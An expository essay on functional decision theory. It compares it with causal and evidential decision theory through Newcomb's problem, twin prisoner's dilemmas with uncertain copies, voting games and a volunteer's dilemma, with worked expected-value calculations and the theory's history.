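# Functional decision theory and why a decision procedure should choose as if its copies exist

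## What functional decision theory asks an agent to do

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a rule for rational choice that takes what an agent believes, wants and observes, and returns what she should do. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as a replacement for the two theories that philosophers have mostly argued about, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Both men worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with an interest in the theory of artificial agents, but they offer FDT as an account of good choices for any agent, including people.

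Functional decision theory (FDT) starts from the idea that a choice is the result of reasoning, and that the same reasoning can happen in more than one place. A twin may think exactly as the agent does, or someone predicting her may work through her reasoning before she does. The reasoning has the same result in each place, and an FDT agent takes this into account when she chooses. But she often cannot tell whether such a twin or predictor exists, and sometimes she cannot tell whether she is the person choosing or only someone's prediction of that person.

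Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the usual place to see the three theories come apart. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if, and only if, the prediction was that the agent would leave box A behind. The predictor has since left. The agent may take both boxes or box B alone. (Dollars here stand for utility, the measure of how much she values an outcome.)

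In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist tells the agent to choose the act with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Taking both boxes cannot empty box B, so she takes both. An evidential decision theorist tells her to choose the act that would be the best news about how things are. Learning that she had taken only box B would be good news, because the box would then almost certainly be full, so she takes one. Yudkowsky and Soares have her ask instead, "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?" She takes one box, because if her procedure outputs "one box", the predictor has very probably foreseen that and filled box B.

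### Three formulas

On all three theories the agent maximises expected utility. For each option she multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the option with the largest total. The quarrel is over which probabilities she should use when she imagines taking an option. Yudkowsky and Soares write the evidential answer like this:

> EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

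P is the agent's probability distribution, her degrees of belief about everything that bears on the problem, and x is what she has observed. An act open to her is a, and V is the value of the outcome. E is the expectation, the average of V weighted by her probabilities. The bar means "given that", OBS and ACT are the variables for her observation and her act, and argmaxₐ gives the act for which the quantity after it is largest. So for each act, she supposes she has learned that she performed it, revises all her beliefs to fit, and calculates the value she then expects. In Newcomb's problem she observes nothing relevant before choosing, so x drops out of the formula. Given that she takes one box, box B is full with probability 0.99, so she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Given that she takes both, she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000.

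The causal formula needs one more ingredient:

> CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

G is a graph whose arrows record what causes what, and "do" is an operation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for such graphs. To carry out do(ACT = a), the agent sets her act to a, recalculates everything that can be reached by following the arrows out of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. No arrow leads from her act to the contents of box B, so her probability p that the box is full is the same whichever act she considers. Taking only box B is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both. A competent predictor can follow this argument too, so she usually finds box B empty.

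Here is the functional version:

> FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

The expression on the left is the act she chooses. The one inside the brackets, with the underlined letters, is a variable in her model of the world. It stands for whatever her decision function, the mathematical rule that leads from her beliefs, goals and observations to a choice, returns when its inputs are P, G and x. She sets that variable to a and follows the arrows in her graph, which now show logical and mathematical dependence as well as causation. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the function to her act and another from the function to the prediction. Box B is full with probability 0.99 if she sets the variable to "one box" and 0.01 if she sets it to "two boxes". The expected payoffs are therefore $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as on EDT, though she calculates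 them differently.

The agent can start reasoning about her function's output before she knows what it is. She can use a variable for the output, just as one can write "the sum of 6288 and 1048" into a calculation before working out the sum. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build a description that contains an accurate description of itself in this way.

### Two calculators

The whole case for FDT rests on the arrow from the function to the prediction, which a causal decision theorist would not draw. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this arrow with calculators. If two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, even of different makes, are both given 6288 + 1048 and one displays 7336, you can be nearly sure that the other does too. Neither display causes the other. They match because both calculators compute the same function, which has only one value for those inputs. Yudkowsky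 and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for this relation, in which the results of two processes agree because both compute the same function.

Now suppose that the calculators in Paris and Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. Their colours match, just as their sums do, but if the owner in Paris had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The colours are merely correlated, so an agent who imagines changing one should not imagine changing the other.

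Two calculators can give the same sum without sharing any causal history. Any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of engineering history, so Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a pair at opposite ends of the universe, one built by humans and one by aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves. These would also agree. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who writes down what the Paris calculator displays depends on the sum both causally and subjunctively.

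Real copies are imperfect: a cosmic ray might strike one calculator's circuits, or a predictor might make a mistake. Such errors weaken the dependence but don't remove it, which is why the Newcomb calculations use the 99% figure. A copy also doesn't have to be a duplicate. For FDT, it can be any process whose result depends on the same decision function as the agent's choice, whether in a twin, a simulation or a predictor's model. In the manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a companion paper, Death hunts a traveller using only an appointment book. If the book is reliable because of how the traveller decides, its entries depend on her decision function.

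However, a predictor's accuracy alone is not enough reason for an FDT agent to take only one box. The same manuscript describes a predictor who looks only at eye colour, in a population where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. This predictor may be very accurate, but a blue-eyed FDT agent who knows the method still takes both boxes, because her reasoning plays no part in the prediction.

This is also where FDT differs from EDT. In the imaginary world of the smoking lesion problem, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them cancer, while 1% of people without the lesion get cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent does the same calculation as in Newcomb's problem, so she doesn't smoke. An FDT agent smokes. Nothing that causes the cancer computes her decision, so her graph has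 no arrow from her decision function to the cancer.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider this example weak because it requires an agent who is ignorant of her own desires, and because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke and the correlation would vanish. They prefer a choice between $1 and $100, with a tiny chance that a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what she otherwise would, after which she needs a $1,000 check-up. An EDT agent who believes that she almost always takes the $1 treats taking the $100 as evidence that a ray has struck her. She expects that taking it would leave her $900 worse off, so she takes the $1, which confirms her belief. CDT and FDT agents take the $100. The example depends on her starting with that odd belief about herself, and a defender of EDT may fairly ask how she came by it.

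The first difference between FDT and CDT is where the agent intervenes. *Cheating Death in Damascus* puts it this way, "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The slogan can mislead, since the theory still tells her which act to perform, not which algorithm to have. But when she imagines choosing differently, she has to imagine more things changing than she would under CDT. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, restates her question as what would happen if FDT's right choice were this or that, and points out that this supposition covers every other FDT agent as well as her present choice. For every output except the one FDT actually gives, the supposition is also a counterpossible, meaning that it supposes something logically impossible, and nobody yet has a full account of how to reason from those.

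### What an observation does

The second departure is that an FDT agent does not condition on her observation. The causal formula has OBS = x after the bar, so a CDT agent discards every possibility in which she would have seen something else. The functional formula has no such term, and x appears only in the name of the variable the agent intervenes on, which is her function's output for x. If she observes y instead, she intervenes on her function's output for y. In either case, the possibilities in which she would have seen something different remain in the sum.

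An agent who follows the theory still uses evidence in ordinary cases. Wei Dai, who worked out a close ancestor of the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), gave an example with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. Her score is logarithmic, a kind that rewards stating the true odds. Suppose the first ball is red. An agent who conditions on that draw reasons that four of the nine remaining balls are red and answers 4/9.

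An agent who does not condition considers every order in which the balls might come out, and asks which answer to the input "first ball red" gives the best average score over all of them. In half of the orders, the first ball is white and her function never receives that input. Those orders add the same amount to the average whatever her answer to it is, so she can ignore them. In the orders that begin with red, the second ball is red four times in nine, so the best answer is 4/9.

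The two methods lead to different choices only when something in the discarded possibilities depends on what she would do on seeing x. This happens when a predictor decides what to show her by first working out how she would respond to x. Her response to x then affects how she fares even where she never sees x. A CDT agent who has seen x ignores those possibilities, while an FDT agent still counts them, and they can outweigh the situation in front of her.

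Many readers object at this point. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an unnamed correspondent grants to Soares that FDT is the best algorithm to have beforehand. But the correspondent argues that a person who cares about her own life from now on, and not about other instances of her reasoning, should do whatever is best given what she now knows, as causal decision theory (CDT) advises. Soares replies that anyone able to commit herself would do well to commit now to following FDT in every problem that begins in her future. That is a good answer for future problems, but he concedes that in problems that have already begun, CDT is internally consistent and no argument could move a true CDT agent. His case there rests on how bad CDT's results look to someone who has not yet picked a theory. The disagreement is thus partly about what a decision theory is for,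 and more examples may not settle it.

### Where the theory came from

Most of these ideas took shape outside academic philosophy. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* to May 2006 and Dai's post to August 2009, on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had started that year. Dai asked the reader to imagine being an AI with access to its own source code. He treated the universe as a program that runs the agent's algorithm as a subroutine. Given an input, the agent finds every place where the program calls the algorithm on that input, and picks the output that makes the whole program run best. His approach became known as updateless decision theory, because the agent judges a choice by how well it does from the starting point, before she takes her observations into account. In 2010 he revised it so that the agent chooses a policy, a plan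 for every possible observation, instead of a single act. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer that version, but their formula leaves it out because the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

Yudkowsky's predecessor to FDT was timeless decision theory, which he summed up in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009): "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", including its output in all other instances and simulations. His longer *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) represents the decision-maker as one of several correlated computations. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), an early version of the companion paper, describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. According to MIRI's October 2017 announcement, *New paper*, the new name comes from treating agents as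 functions from goals and observations to actions.

Soares and Levinstein credit earlier, related ideas to the academic philosophers David Gauthier, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) defends taking one box within causal decision theory. Spohn's agent uses a "reflexive" model, which also represents how her beliefs, desires and intentions bring about her actions. FDT reached a wide academic readership when the *Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), three years after the first drafts had gone online.

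### Acting as if, and the missing copy

Yudkowsky's "as though" describes how an FDT agent weighs her options. For each possible output of her decision function, she imagines a scenario in which the function returns that output and everything that depends on the function changes to match. She does not believe that she controls the past or that a signal travels from her to the predictor, and she need not believe that copies of her exist. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the imagined scenarios to notes on scratch paper and write that "Hypotheticals are not themselves beliefs".

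An FDT agent in Newcomb's problem knows that she will take one box, so she is 99% sure that box B is full. One objection is that she should then take the extra $1,000 as well. But her confidence that the box is full depends on her function returning "one box". To evaluate taking both, she has to imagine it returning "two boxes", and in that scenario the box is probably empty. Imagining this doesn't change her belief about the actual box.

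FDT, like other decision theories, reasons from scenarios that will not happen. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a deterministic agent in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, so every alternative she considers is something she will not do. A CDT agent facing a perfect predictor imagines scenarios in which the predictor errs, though she knows this cannot happen. Everyone who deliberates has to imagine some impossibilities, and the theories differ over which ones to use.

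What she does believe about copies enters the sum separately, as a probability. The formulas above assume that she knows her graph. For an agent who does not, a note in the manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* supplies a more general formula, which in the notation used here is:

> U(a) = Σᵢ P(Gᵢ) × E(V | doᵢ(FDT(P̲, G̲) = a))

U(a) is the worth of output a. Each Gᵢ is a graph that might be the true one, P(Gᵢ) is her probability that it is, doᵢ is the intervention carried out on that graph, and Σᵢ sums over all the graphs. One graph has an arrow from her function to the other person's choice, and another lacks it. If she thinks it 10% likely that a stranger reasons as she does, she keeps that probability, and the stranger's choice changes with hers only in the graphs that make up that 10%. An uncertain copy therefore affects her decision in proportion to its probability and to what is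 at stake. For many problems one can calculate a break-even probability, at which two choices are equally good.

A copy can be absent in three different ways. In the simplest, the other party does not run your decision function, because the supposed twin reasons differently at the decisive step or the predictor relies on something other than your reasoning. You know that you are real and that your choice will determine what your own body does. You are unsure only whether anything else depends on that choice.

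Your own body may also not be running the function. A predictor who wants to know how you would respond to some sight has to work out your response whether or not you ever see it. If you never do, the thoughts you would have had occur only in the predictor's model, if they occur at all. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account of a case like this, the FDT agent reasons that the predictor is predicting her procedure and that her body is "(maybe)" implementing it. Soares suggests that such an agent think of herself as not yet sure whether her situation is consistent or merely a scenario the predictor is considering. This picture helps when the agent is really unsure, but the same advice follows from the formula even if she is certain that she is flesh and blood.

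Finally, what you see may suggest that the prediction has failed. Suppose a blackmailer threatens only people she predicts will pay. You are someone who refuses, but you receive a threat anyway, so she has evidently mispredicted you. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that you should still refuse, provided that such errors are rare enough. You bear a loss in this case, but being someone who refuses spares you the threat whenever she predicts you correctly.

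## A prisoner's dilemma with a twin who may not reason as you do

Two people in separate rooms must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. In the version near the start of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the players are psychological twins. Each knows that the other reasons as she does and weighs the same considerations. They cannot communicate, and neither choice affects the other. Dollars stand for utility here too, so if the agent cares at all about her twin's winnings, the figures already reflect that.

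The prisoner's dilemma is much older than FDT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation, and in early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. In every version, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

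A CDT agent defects on her twin because nothing she does can change her twin's choice. If her twin cooperates, defecting gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if her twin defects, it gets her $1,000 instead of nothing. Defecting therefore dominates cooperating. Her twin reasons the same way, so they both defect and leave with $1,000 each.

An FDT agent cooperates. In her graph, arrows run from her decision function to both her act and her twin's. If she imagines the function returning "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000; if she imagines it returning "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. She never considers outcomes in which only one twin defects, because no output of their shared function produces them.

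An EDT agent also cooperates, since learning that she had cooperated would be good news about her twin. Causal decision theorists object to this reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperating with a twin as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is evidence that the twin will cooperate but does not cause her to. An FDT agent can agree that her choice has no effect on her twin's, and denies only that she should hold her twin's choice fixed while she imagines changing her own.

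Suppose the CDT agent thinks it 1% likely that her twin will cooperate. She then values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. The $10,000 looks odd because anyone who cooperates with an exact twin should expect $1,000,000, since the twin will cooperate too. A causal decision theorist can answer that the $10,000 measures what cooperating would bring about, given the agent's current beliefs about her twin's choice, which she can't influence, and is not a forecast of what cooperators earn.

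The philosopher David Lewis defended defection in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). He redescribed the game so that each player may take or leave $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. This is Newcomb's problem with the other player's choice in place of the prediction. Lewis would take the $1,000 however alike the two players were, and however certain they were of deciding alike. His choice would not affect whether he got the million, so taking the $1,000 would leave him $1,000 better off either way. His position is consistent, and it does not depend on doubting that the twin is really a twin.

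### When the twin may be a stranger

Suppose you are playing a prisoner's dilemma and know only that the other player might reason as you do. Let p be your probability that she runs your decision function, in which case she will do whatever you do. If she doesn't run it, she cooperates with a fixed probability f, regardless of your choice. Your payoffs are then as follows.

| The other player | Probability | You cooperate | You defect |
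|---|---|---|---|
| runs your function | p | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| does not, and cooperates | (1 − p) × f | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| does not, and defects | (1 − p) × (1 − f) | $0 | $1,000 |

Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding up gives:

> U(cooperate) = p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × f × $1,000,000
>
> U(defect) = $1,000 + (1 − p) × f × $1,000,000

The last term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when you subtract one from the other:

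> U(cooperate) − U(defect) = p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

The stranger's habits, f, have dropped out. You should cooperate whenever p × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, so the break-even probability is 0.1%.

Suppose p is 1%. If strangers cooperate half the time, cooperating is worth $505,000 to you and defecting $496,000. If strangers cooperate only one time in ten, the figures fall to $109,000 and $100,000. You get more when strangers cooperate more often, but in both cases cooperating is worth $9,000 more than defecting.

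If the other player is not a copy of you, cooperating costs you the $1,000 bonus and gains you nothing, but if she is a copy, your function's output also determines whether she cooperates, and cooperating leaves you $999,000 better off. Cooperating is therefore like paying $1,000 for a ticket that pays $1,000,000 with probability p, where p is the probability that she is a copy. Buying the ticket can make sense even if you are 99% sure that it will lose.

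The quantity p is easy to confuse with the chance that the other player is nice. You may believe that seven strangers in ten would cooperate, out of kindness or because of a rule they learned as children. This is a belief about f, and it gives you no reason to cooperate. Against a machine that always cooperates, p is zero and an FDT agent defects. On the other hand, a copy may have different tastes and speak a different language, as long as she settles this particular choice by the same reasoning. (How similar the reasoning has to be is a harder question, which predictors make more pressing.)

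Suppose also that with probability q the other player works out what your function will output and does the opposite. Cooperating then wins only if (p − q) × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000. In most settings such a contrarian is much less likely than someone who thinks as you do, and you can ignore her. But if your p is only a few tenths of a percent, a comparable q could reverse your decision. The 0.1% threshold follows from the payoffs, but an agent whose p is close to it probably can't estimate p and q finely enough to know whether to cooperate.

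The result also depends on the bonus for defecting being the same whatever the other player does. This is also true in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each may keep their cap or give it to the other. Keeping your cap leaves you one cap better off whether or not the other person gives you theirs. In games like this, if the bonus is b and mutual cooperation beats mutual defection by g, the break-even probability is b / (g + b).

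If a lone defector in the twin dilemma instead gets $1,101,000, with everything else unchanged, defecting on a cooperator pays an extra $101,000, while defecting on a defector still pays an extra $1,000. The break-even probability of facing a copy is still 0.1% if strangers never cooperate, but it rises to about 9.2% if they always do. An FDT agent in this game therefore has to consider how likely strangers are to cooperate as well as how likely it is to be facing a copy.

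Lewis found an equivalent threshold for EDT. For these payoffs, EDT favours leaving the thousand only if your partner's choice matches yours with an average reliability above 50.05%. Someone who is your copy with probability 0.1% and otherwise tosses a coin matches you exactly 50.05% of the time. Lewis concluded that even a very poor replica can create a Newcomb problem, and he thought prisoner's dilemmas "deplorably common in real life".

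An FDT agent may still defect on partners with whom an EDT agent would cooperate. Suppose both players grew up in the same village, where people tend to be either trusting or suspicious. An EDT agent who is unsure how her upbringing affected her may treat her own cooperation as evidence that the other player will cooperate. If the upbringing influences the other player without going through anything like the agent's decision function, an FDT agent counts that influence towards f, so she can expect the two choices to match quite often and still assign a very low p.

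### A bonus too large to give up

Raise the bonus for defecting to $50,000. Mutual cooperation still pays $1,000,000 each, but mutual defection now pays $50,000 each, and a lone defector gets $1,050,000. You think it 4% likely that the other player is a copy. The same calculation gives:

> U(cooperate) − U(defect) = 0.04 × $1,000,000 − $50,000 = −$10,000

Under FDT, you should therefore defect. If the other player is a copy, cooperating gains you $950,000, which at 4% is an expected gain of $38,000. If she isn't, cooperating loses you $50,000, which at 96% is an expected loss of $48,000. Cooperating would be better only if p were above 5%. With the original $1,000 bonus, p only had to be above 0.1%, so 4% was enough.

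This is why "act as if your copies exist" is only a rough summary of FDT. An agent who followed that slogan whatever the odds would treat p as 1, cooperate, and accept an expected loss of $10,000. An FDT agent keeps p at 4% and defects. If the other player turns out to be a copy, each collects $50,000 instead of the million they would have had by cooperating. But the agent cannot know this in advance, and at 4% cooperating is a poor gamble.

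### Dividing a problem into cases

People often object that real twins and predictors are never perfect, so FDT's answers about perfect ones have little bearing on real choices. Soares replies that any problem with an imperfect copy can be split into a case where the copy matches the agent and a case where it does not. The agent works out the value of each option in each case, weights those values by the probabilities of the cases, and adds them up. CDT, EDT and FDT agree on how to add, and they agree that the agent should defect against a stranger. So anyone who rejects FDT's answer to the mixed problem must already reject its answer about a perfect copy. Soares calls this a theorem but only sketches it informally.

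The reply works against someone who would cooperate with a twin who is certain to reason as she does, but who goes back to CDT as soon as there is any doubt. At p = 99%, she would be giving up a 99% chance of gaining $999,000 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,000. If she accepts that cooperating is worth that much when the twin is certain to reason as she does, she must also accept that its expected value is higher than that of defecting at 99%.

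The method also reproduces the figures for Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's model includes a separate variable for whether the predictor is accurate, which is true with probability 0.99 and does not depend on the agent's decision function. If the predictor is accurate, one-boxing is better by $999,000. If not, she has predicted the opposite of the agent's choice, and two-boxing is better by $1,001,000. Weighted by probability, these advantages are $989,010 and $10,010, so one-boxing is better by $979,000 on average, which matches the difference between the $990,000 and $11,000 that FDT assigns to the two options. The result is the same if the predictor instead matches the agent perfectly 98% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin.

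However, reasoning by cases can go wrong when the agent's choice affects which case she is in. Suppose a student divides her future into "will pass" and "won't pass". She reasons that if she is going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and if she is going to fail, it won't have helped, so she decides not to study. She ignores that studying makes passing more likely. In the terms of Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, her states are not independent of her acts.

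An FDT agent can make a similar mistake if she is careless about what "match" means. Suppose p is 1% and strangers cooperate one time in ten. The other player will do the same as her with probability 10.9% if she cooperates but 90.1% if she defects, because most strangers defect anyway. If she used 10.9% for both options, she would conclude that defecting was better by $783,000. She should instead use the probability that the other player runs her function, which is 1% whichever option she considers. Cooperating then comes out $9,000 ahead, as before.

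The chance of facing a copy can even depend on what you choose. Suppose an organiser works through each player's reasoning and always predicts their choice correctly. She seats predicted cooperators opposite strangers, half of whom cooperate. She gives predicted defectors a 20% chance of facing a twin and an 80% chance of facing one of these strangers. Cooperating is worth $500,000 on average and defecting $401,000, because defecting brings a risk of meeting a twin who also defects. So you should cooperate, even though you will then certainly face a stranger. An FDT agent gets this right by drawing an arrow from its decision function to the seating plan. Using one fixed probability of facing a copy for both options would not work here.

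A causal decision theorist can also split the problem into cases, but she divides it by what the other player does. Defecting pays her $1,000 more whether the other player cooperates or defects. Her choice has no causal influence on which case is real, so the division is sound by her standards. She can even accept Soares's division, then split the "copy" case again by whether the copy cooperates, and she will still defect in every case.

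Schwarz's textbook distinguishes several kinds of independence, which help clarify the disagreement. The twin's choice is causally independent of the agent's, which is all that CDT requires. It is not probabilistically independent, because you can infer one twin's choice from the other's. If we assume that both run the same function on the same inputs, the choices are not logically independent either, since "I defect and she cooperates" is then impossible.

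Both sides reason by cases, but they disagree about which facts to hold fixed when comparing options. A CDT agent holds fixed what her twin does, so when she imagines switching from cooperating to defecting, she imagines that their choices no longer match. An FDT agent holds fixed whether her twin runs her function, so she imagines a twin who runs it switching too. Each can then claim that her choice is dominant, the CDT agent because defecting is better whatever the twin does, and the FDT agent because cooperating is better as long as the twins choose alike.

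Soares's argument cannot settle which division is right, because it leaves open what to do when the copy is perfect. He would say that a CDT agent who imagines defecting on a cooperating twin is imagining the impossible. The CDT agent can answer that the FDT agent also relies on impossible suppositions. But the argument does show that pointing out that real copies are imperfect doesn't help a defender of CDT. If defecting is right when a copy is likely enough to matter, it must also be right against a perfect twin. Lewis accepted that, but many people who are tempted to defect on a stranger would not.

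### Pragmatic FDT

An agent who wants to use these calculations has to find possible copies and judge how likely they are to be real. FDT's formulas take that work as already done. A variant known as Pragmatic FDT tells her to search for copies, and to follow CDT unless the search turns up something useful. It has four steps:

1. Work out which act CDT recommends and how much that act is worth. This is the baseline.
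2. Look for processes elsewhere in the world that seem to match your own decision process. Two processes match if you can turn one into the other by relabelling its inputs and outputs, and they only have to match on the choice at hand. You might compare their code or, if you cannot see inside, try a wide range of inputs and look for one on which they diverge.
3. For each possible match, find the plan that would be best if the match were real and the other process followed the plan too. Then weight it by the probability that the match is real. In the remaining possibilities, assume that the world behaves as CDT supposes.
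4. If the best of these plans is worth more than the baseline, follow it. If none is, do what CDT recommends.

In the original dilemma, suppose p is 1% and strangers cooperate half the time. CDT recommends defecting, which gives a baseline of $496,000 if the agent assumes that a copy would also defect. The search finds one possible match, the other player. If the match is real, the best plan is to cooperate. Weighted by p, cooperating is worth $505,000, so the agent cooperates. With the $50,000 bonus and p at 4%, the baseline is $530,000 and cooperating is worth $520,000, so the agent defects.

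These answers agree with FDT's only because of how the agent set her baseline. CDT does not require her to assume that a copy would defect. She might think the other player is 50% likely to cooperate, whether or not that player is a copy. In the original dilemma, her baseline would then be $501,000, and the break-even probability would be 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The more optimistic she is about the other player at the start, the more evidence of a match she needs before she cooperates. This is odd, because f drops out of FDT's calculation.

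The main attraction of Pragmatic FDT is that it needs no general theory of impossible suppositions or definition of when two algorithms are the same. The agent uses whatever methods people already use to judge whether two programs do the same job. In the smoking lesion problem, she finds nothing in the lesion that matches her decision process, so she follows CDT and smokes. If she finds a copy but CDT already recommends the act that is best for both of them, she still follows CDT.

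But the agent's choice now depends on how well she searches. If she and her twin overlook each other, both defect and each gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Two agents with the same evidence and goals may also choose differently because one searched for longer. Perhaps this is unavoidable for anyone with limited time, and an agent who assumed there was a match somewhere would make worse mistakes.

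Read literally, the procedure can also miss copies that matter only in combination, because it has the agent pick the single best match. Suppose two strangers each decide whether to give you a million dollars, and you can either take a $1,000 bonus or leave it. You think each stranger has a 0.06% chance of being a copy of you, and a copy will give you the million if and only if you leave the bonus. Leaving the bonus therefore gains you an expected $600 from each possible match. Neither match alone is worth more than the bonus, so the procedure has you take it. FDT's sum over graphs includes both matches, which are worth $1,200 together, so an FDT agent leaves the bonus.

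## A thousand copies who each see a different number

An agent who is certain that she has copies must still work out what happens when they all make the same sacrifice. Yudkowsky and Soares close their paper with a case where the sacrifice is worth making. Ten agents each decide, without conferring, whether to spend $1,000 to get into a voting booth. If all ten vote, each receives $1,000,000. Otherwise, nobody receives anything.

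If all ten run the same decision function, an FDT agent compares two scenarios. In one, the function returns "vote", everyone votes, and she ends up $999,000 ahead. In the other, everyone stays at home and she gets nothing. So she votes for her own sake. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point about twins in a prisoner's dilemma, who cooperate without caring about each other's winnings.

A CDT agent takes the other nine votes as fixed. Her own vote matters only if all nine of the others vote, so she votes if she thinks that more than 0.1% likely. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten agents who know they all follow CDT will stay at home unless they are already convinced that the others will vote, but these payoffs require less confidence than that. If an agent treats the nine votes as independent, she only needs to think each person a little over 46% likely to vote, since 0.464 to the ninth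 power is about 0.1%. Ten CDT agents may therefore all vote or all stay at home, depending on what they expect of each other at the start. This makes the voting game a weaker case against CDT than the twin dilemma, where a CDT agent defects whatever she expects.

The same 46% threshold applies to an FDT agent who is unsure whether the others are her copies. Suppose she thinks each of the other nine has an independent chance of running her function, and that anyone who doesn't run it will stay at home. If that chance is 50%, voting gains her about $950 on average. If it is 40%, voting loses her about $740. With only one possible twin, a 0.1% chance was enough, but here the result is spoiled for everybody if even one of the nine doesn't run her function.

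Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* applies similar reasoning to ordinary elections. CDT implies that each of Kang's voters decided the election if he beats Kodos by 8,001 votes to 8,000, but that none of them did if he wins by 8,003 to 8,000. An FDT voter asks what would have happened if everyone who reasons as she does had voted differently, and a few dozen such people could have decided either election. But if she has a hundred copies and expects a margin of ten thousand, their votes together would not change the result, so she should stay at home.

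### A volunteer who never gets paid

*FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, by the LessWrong writer loops (2026), describes a game in which having copies doesn't help an agent. A thousand identical agents have the same deterministic decision procedure and the same observations, and they cannot communicate. Each can do nothing or volunteer, which costs $1. If at least one agent volunteers, everyone who did nothing receives $1,000,000, but the volunteers receive nothing. The agents all know these rules, and each cares only about her own payoff.

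Since the agents all decide alike, either they all volunteer and lose $1 each, or none of them does and each gets $0. An FDT agent therefore doesn't volunteer. CDT and EDT agents don't either, because a volunteer always loses $1 and anyone else gets at least $0.

Having copies makes more difference to a generous agent. If the other 999 people are strangers whom she expects to keep their dollar, she would happily pay $1 to make them all millionaires. But if they are her copies, she has no reason to pay, because they would all pay too and nobody would be left to collect the money.

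If the agents could toss coins, loops notes, FDT agents would each volunteer with some small probability. The best probability is about 0.69%, which gives seven volunteers on average and a one-in-a-thousand chance that nobody volunteers. Each agent can then expect about $992,000.

### Choosing for every number at once

In this version, each agent is told her own serial number from 1 to 1,000. The payoffs stay the same, but because each agent sees a different number, one can volunteer while the others don't. CDT and EDT agents still never volunteer, since an agent who knows her number can only lose by volunteering.

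An FDT agent's behavior depends on whether she chooses an act or a policy. In the formula for choosing acts, an agent who sees the number 7 intervenes on her function's output for the input "7". loops is unsure what she would then do, but believes she would treat the other agents' choices as independent of hers, because their inputs differ, and so would never volunteer.

That is right if she counts only what happens to number 7. But the formula does not condition on her observation, so the other 999 numbers she might have had remain in the sum. If no copy with another number volunteers, returning "volunteer" for 7 costs her $1 in the one case in a thousand where she is number 7 and brings her $1,000,000 in the other 999. Under this reading of the formula, she should volunteer unless she is at least 99.9% sure that someone else will.

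The group still does badly when all thousand agents do this calculation, each for her own number. If they share the same doubts about one another, they all volunteer and lose $1 each. If they are all sure that somebody else will volunteer, nobody does. They would succeed if they all started out expecting only number 1 to volunteer, but the calculation doesn't give them that belief.

An agent who chooses a policy avoids this. She picks a complete plan for all thousand numbers and only then looks up what it says about her own:

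> FDT(P, G) = argmax_π E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲) = π))

Here π is a policy, and an agent who observes x performs the act π(x). Yudkowsky and Soares prefer this version but confine it to two footnotes. Arbital presents FDT this way from the start.

Before she takes her number into account, the agent is equally likely to have any of them, so the value of a policy is its average payoff over all thousand. If nobody volunteers, the average is $0. The best policy has exactly one volunteer, which raises the average to almost $999,000, about $7,000 more than the best coin. Each further volunteer lowers the average by about $1,000, until it reaches −$1 when all thousand volunteer.

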